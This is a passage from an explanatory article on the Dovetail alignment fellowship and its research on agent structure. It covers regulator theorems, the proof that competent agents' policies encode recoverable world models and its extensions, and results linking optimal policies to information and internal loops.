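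That would be good for the field, but it wouldn't necessarily help Dovetail. Its leaders hoped to benefit from the training themselves by keeping people for a year or more, but a fellow with only a 10-week contract has good reason to take a longer job elsewhere. Once Resolution starts hiring juniors, the two will compete for some of the same people. Dovetail's best argument to a funder would then be that its agenda differs from Resolution's, since Altair left game theory out of it and the projects Gillen lists don't include world models. The two agendas overlap most in the study of concepts, where Resolution has much more experience.

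Gillen thinks this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and his team joined Resolution partly to try using AI to speed up the research. Timing is a bigger concern for Dovetail because it mainly trains newcomers, who first have to learn which questions are worth asking, while experienced researchers can start using AI this way at once. Dovetail is relying on there being enough time for newcomers to use what they learn.

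## What has the group produced?

So far, Dovetail has mostly published posts on LessWrong, plus at least two papers in 2026. The first group of fellows wrote eight posts in their first three months. In his *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair classifies four as explainers, two as posts with small original results and two as opinion pieces.

### The first cohort's posts

Judging by their summaries in Dovetail's *Our Writings*, both opinion pieces are about concepts. In one, a fellow rejects the natural abstractions hypothesis, the idea that different minds arrive at the same concepts because the world itself divides up that way. The fellow thinks minds that do converge do so almost entirely because they resemble each other. The other seems to be a dialogue about ontology identification, which roughly means finding out what concepts an AI thinks in. Its author considers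 this a bottleneck for many alignment problems.

The post on lookup tables is probably one of the small results. It examines the intuition that a large enough table needs a longer program than a rule that computes the same answers. One explainer goes through a proof that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. The same fellows also wrote several posts about two older theorems that seem at first to settle part of the agent structure problem. At least one of those posts probably came after the first eight.

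The first is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system it regulates, meaning the two share a structure. In their set-up, the system is in a random state, the regulator responds with an action, and the state and action together produce an output. A good regulator makes the output as predictable as possible.

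The theorem is much weaker than its title suggests. The best and simplest regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, and Conant and Ashby count that fixed rule as the model. But the rule can be "do the same thing whatever happens", so a spring that always pulls a door shut would count as a model of the wind. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the fellows' other small result, extends the theorem to a regulator with imperfect knowledge of its environment. Readers of Harwood's explainer, *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, disagreed about whether the theorem's set-up fits a thermostat, which measures the effects of its own earlier actions. Harwood suggested chaining steps together, but one reader saw no practical benefit in dividing a thermostat's continuous operation into steps.

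The second theorem is the internal model principle. *The Internal Model Principle* gives the usual one-sentence version, that a feedback regulator must contain "a dynamic model of its environment", and adds that every word of that sentence needs a footnote. For example, a device that perfectly cancels a steady hum must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency. Faustino covered the principle in two posts, first in a simplified form and then in its general form in *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*.

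A reader of Harwood's post complained that the theorem seemed to assume its own conclusion. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right", and explained that the theorem's originators considered its assumptions natural for any controller that is doing its job. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani similarly argues that both theorems' definition of an internal model is so permissive that it covers systems that don't use one. Thobani thinks a real model has to make predictions that represent things in the outside system, in a form the agent can use. The fellows were therefore explaining two theorems that couldn't do what Dovetail needed, though finding out exactly why was useful.

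### Altair's verdict

In early 2025, Altair wrote that the group had no papers because he didn't think it had any results yet. He evidently didn't count the two small ones. He wrote of his own work, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result."

Another reason for the lack of papers, besides the training time and the four separate projects, was that Altair had encouraged the fellows to write explainers, which take time away from new work. He still thought explainers were worth writing, because most research is badly explained and writing one shows the author where their own understanding stops. Other three-month programmes do produce papers, but he thought most of those projects either involved training a small model and running an experiment on it, or had a leader with a backlog of ideas, like a professor with a lab. He also called the lack of papers "somewhat a skill issue on my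 part", since he knew of people who had produced in three months the kind of results he wanted.

Altair didn't want to write papers for their own sake, and thought that papers based on what the group had by then would mostly waste readers' time. But he was open to the argument that aiming for papers would lead to more results, not just more papers. This argument has some merit, because writing a paper on a theorem requires settling the definitions and working out what is new, the steps where work on the agent structure problem had stalled. The group did write papers the following year, but by then it also had more money and time, so it is unclear whether aiming for papers led to more results.

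Altair had given up on computer-checked proofs of the two control theorems because of the cost, which is probably less of an obstacle now. By late 2026 AI agents were writing very long proofs in Lean, and the good regulator theorem is fairly simple.

### A world model recovered from behaviour

The second cohort started from a better theorem. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind rather than Dovetail, proved that anyone can reconstruct how a sufficiently capable agent's environment works by giving the agent goals and watching what it does.

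Their environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and fixed probabilities determine which state comes next. The agent always sees which state it is in and never acts at random. It accepts goals such as "reach this state, then that one", and the number of steps in a goal is its depth. The agent must also be competent, which means that for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times that of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

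Write *P* for the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and *P̂* for the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's choices. Then, for *n* greater than 1,

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

The proof turns goals into bets. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) includes a toy world in which a robot moves along a corridor with five positions. The robot can try to move left or right, but its wheels sometimes slip and it stays where it is. Suppose trying to move right from the middle works 35% of the time, and an observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's choices alone.

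The observer puts the robot at one end of the corridor and gives it an either-or goal about 20 attempts to move right from the middle. If the robot's first move is to the left, at most *k* of the attempts must succeed. If its first move is to the right, more than *k* must succeed. The robot can't change how often its wheels slip, so it can only use its first move to bet on the likelier outcome. A perfect robot bets on more than 3 successes when *k* is 3, and on at most 12 when *k* is 12. It switches between *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, so the observer concludes that the move works about 6 or 7 times in 20, or 30–35% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and next state gives a model of the whole corridor.

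Deeper goals allow more attempts and so a better estimate. For the 35% move, the formula guarantees that a perfect agent reveals the figure to within about 7 percentage points at depth 101, and to within 0.7 points at depth 10,001. At depth 10,001, even an agent only a tenth as successful as the best possible one would reveal it to within about 2 points. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not reveal anything, by constructing one whose choices are optimal whatever the probabilities are.

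They also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee no longer applied, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts. This is encouraging for using the idea on real systems, although 20 states is tiny.

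For Dovetail, the theorem's main limitation is that it is about behaviour. Richens and colleagues point out that they show the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant lookup table copied from a planning robot would place the same bets, so the observer could extract the same world model from the table. The theorem therefore establishes that the policy must contain this information, which is more than the good regulator theorem does, but it does not show whether anything inside the system resembles an agent.

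### What Cifuentes added

Santiago Cifuentes, one of the fellows who started in November 2025, removed two of the theorem's assumptions and weakened a third.

Cifuentes first allowed the agent to act at random. Suppose one side of a bet has a 60% chance of winning and the other 40%. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its side wins half the time, which is 83% of the best possible rate, so it may count as quite competent even though its choices reveal nothing about which side is more likely to win. He got around this by looking at which side the agent favours, since a competent agent has to favour the more likely side once the odds are uneven enough. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the bound is looser than before, and *δ* now has to be below one half. The method fails at one half because an agent that tosses a coin for every bet always achieves at least half the best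 possible chance of success.

He compares this to testing whether a number is prime. A well-known randomized test needs only basic facts about arithmetic, while the corresponding test without randomness depends on deeper mathematics. Randomness can likewise let an agent manage with a rougher understanding of its world, though it still needs some understanding.

The second assumption was that the agent always sees which state it is in. Cifuentes proves that the result for random agents holds without this assumption, even if every state looks the same. This means that a robot that never knows where it is can still reveal a map of the corridor, which he admits is counterintuitive.

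The goals never required the robot to find its way. After placing its bet, it can wander at random, because it has no deadline and will eventually have tried to move right from the middle 20 times. It needs to know only the odds and enough arithmetic to tell which side of the bet is more likely. It can even achieve a goal without realizing it. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if the goals carried a penalty for taking too long. The result does fail in general if the goals concern what the agent observes rather than the underlying states. For example, if everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing the probabilities at all.

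This part of the extension is less reassuring than it sounds. It covers a more realistic kind of world, but it also shows that the original proof tests whether an agent knows certain probabilities and hardly tests whether it can navigate its environment.

Cifuentes's third change, which may be the most useful, is to need only goals with two alternatives, such as "8 successes in a row, or 20 failures in a row". By comparison, "at most 6 successes in 20 attempts" written out in full is a list of 60,460 acceptable sequences. In the corridor, a perfect robot that never acts at random would bet on 8 successes over 20 failures, but on 20 failures over 9 successes. The true figure must therefore be between about 34.6% and 36.5%, a much narrower range than the first method gave. In general, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than 1/√*n*.

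The simpler goals also have a drawback. The robot has about a 0.023% chance of 8 successes in a row and about a 0.018% chance of 20 failures in a row. An agent that nearly always fails either way would have little reason to learn the difference, and nobody would ordinarily train it to. The theorem defines competence relative to the best possible agent, so it requires good judgement even about almost hopeless tasks.

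### Bits and loops

Harwood, Faustino and Altair approached the same question differently, starting from a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. The group explained the theorem in a post and then in a sequel, *Proof Explained*. It compares "blind" policies, which act without observing the world, with "sighted" ones. A blind policy can still make the world more predictable, as the spring on the door does. A sighted policy can beat the best blind one by at most the number of bits of information its actions share with the state of the world. This links success to information, but only for a single step and a single kind of goal.

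In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) extend the idea to agents that collect reward over time. They consider the goals used by Richens and colleagues unnatural and require an agent to be optimal for only one reward function. They prove that if an observer initially knows nothing about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, learning the optimal policy provides exactly *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment.

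The five-position corridor has two actions, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies, or ways to assign a move to each position. If the robot earns a reward for being at the right-hand end, each policy is best in an equal share of all possible five-state worlds. This is because swapping the effects of "left" and "right" wherever two policies differ turns any world where the first is best into one where the second is best, so the two sets of worlds are the same size. Ties are too rare to affect the calculation. Learning the best policy therefore reduces the possible worlds to one thirty-second of the original number, which is five bits of information. The result is the same for any reward that isn't equal everywhere, and for the usual ways of adding up reward over time.

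This is a neat result, and probably the first that Altair would count as his own. He had hoped to have the material for a coherent paper by the end of 2024. But *n* log *m* bits is also exactly the space needed to write the policy down as a table, so the theorem is no better than the earlier one for distinguishing an agent from a table. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a world model takes. They assume that the policy is exactly optimal, has no memory and never acts at random. They list near-optimal policies as an obvious next step, and that step matters most because trained systems are rarely optimal.

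Winter Cross's *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* comes closest of the group's results to describing the inside of an agent. Cross considers a world that keeps growing, along with the set of goals in it, and asks how quickly a policy's total success grows. A lookup table has a finite number of entries and takes one default action for everything else. Once the world outgrows the table, the table's success can't grow faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action.

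Any policy that does better than every such default must therefore take at least two different actions in infinitely many situations each. A machine with a finite number of internal states can do that only by returning to some of them, so it must contain at least two distinct loops. This is a real but small step from behaviour to structure. It rules out lookup tables without Altair's limit on length, but very simple programs also have loops, and Cross acknowledges that having them is a long way from what would make a policy an agent. No finite series of tests could establish that a policy is robust in this sense.

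Other projects produced less. Harwood and a collaborator planned to try for a bounty on natural latents, a formal version of the idea that different minds can share concepts, but others published a proof just before the pair started. They continued the project to gain experience with the proofs. Harwood has also written an explainer of condensation, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, who is now at Resolution. Altair has announced another round of talks by fellows, presumably those who began in summer 2026.

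### Outside attention

Few people outside the group have assessed any of this in print. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* found no critiques of Altair's agenda, which is unsurprising given how little the project had published. The review listed several standard alignment problems that the work might help with. Altair removed one, about whether humans could be full parties to a bargain between superintelligent systems. He added that he didn't intend to "solve" most of the others, only to help people understand them.

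*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to simulate the environments AI agents work in, uses a 2025 proof, evidently that of Richens and colleagues, to argue that general-purpose agents need world models. This suggests some interest in Dovetail's question among people who build AI agents, but it isn't evidence that anyone outside the field has used Dovetail's own results.

The most useful outside criticism may be Thobani's, though it wasn't aimed at Dovetail. Thobani wants a model to make predictions that the agent itself can use. The theorem that Cifuentes extended meets half of that standard, since the recovered probabilities predict what the world will do, but the observer gets them rather than the agent. Cifuentes has written that he would like to find a more general definition of a world model, and he would have to decide whether that definition should require the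 agent to use the model.
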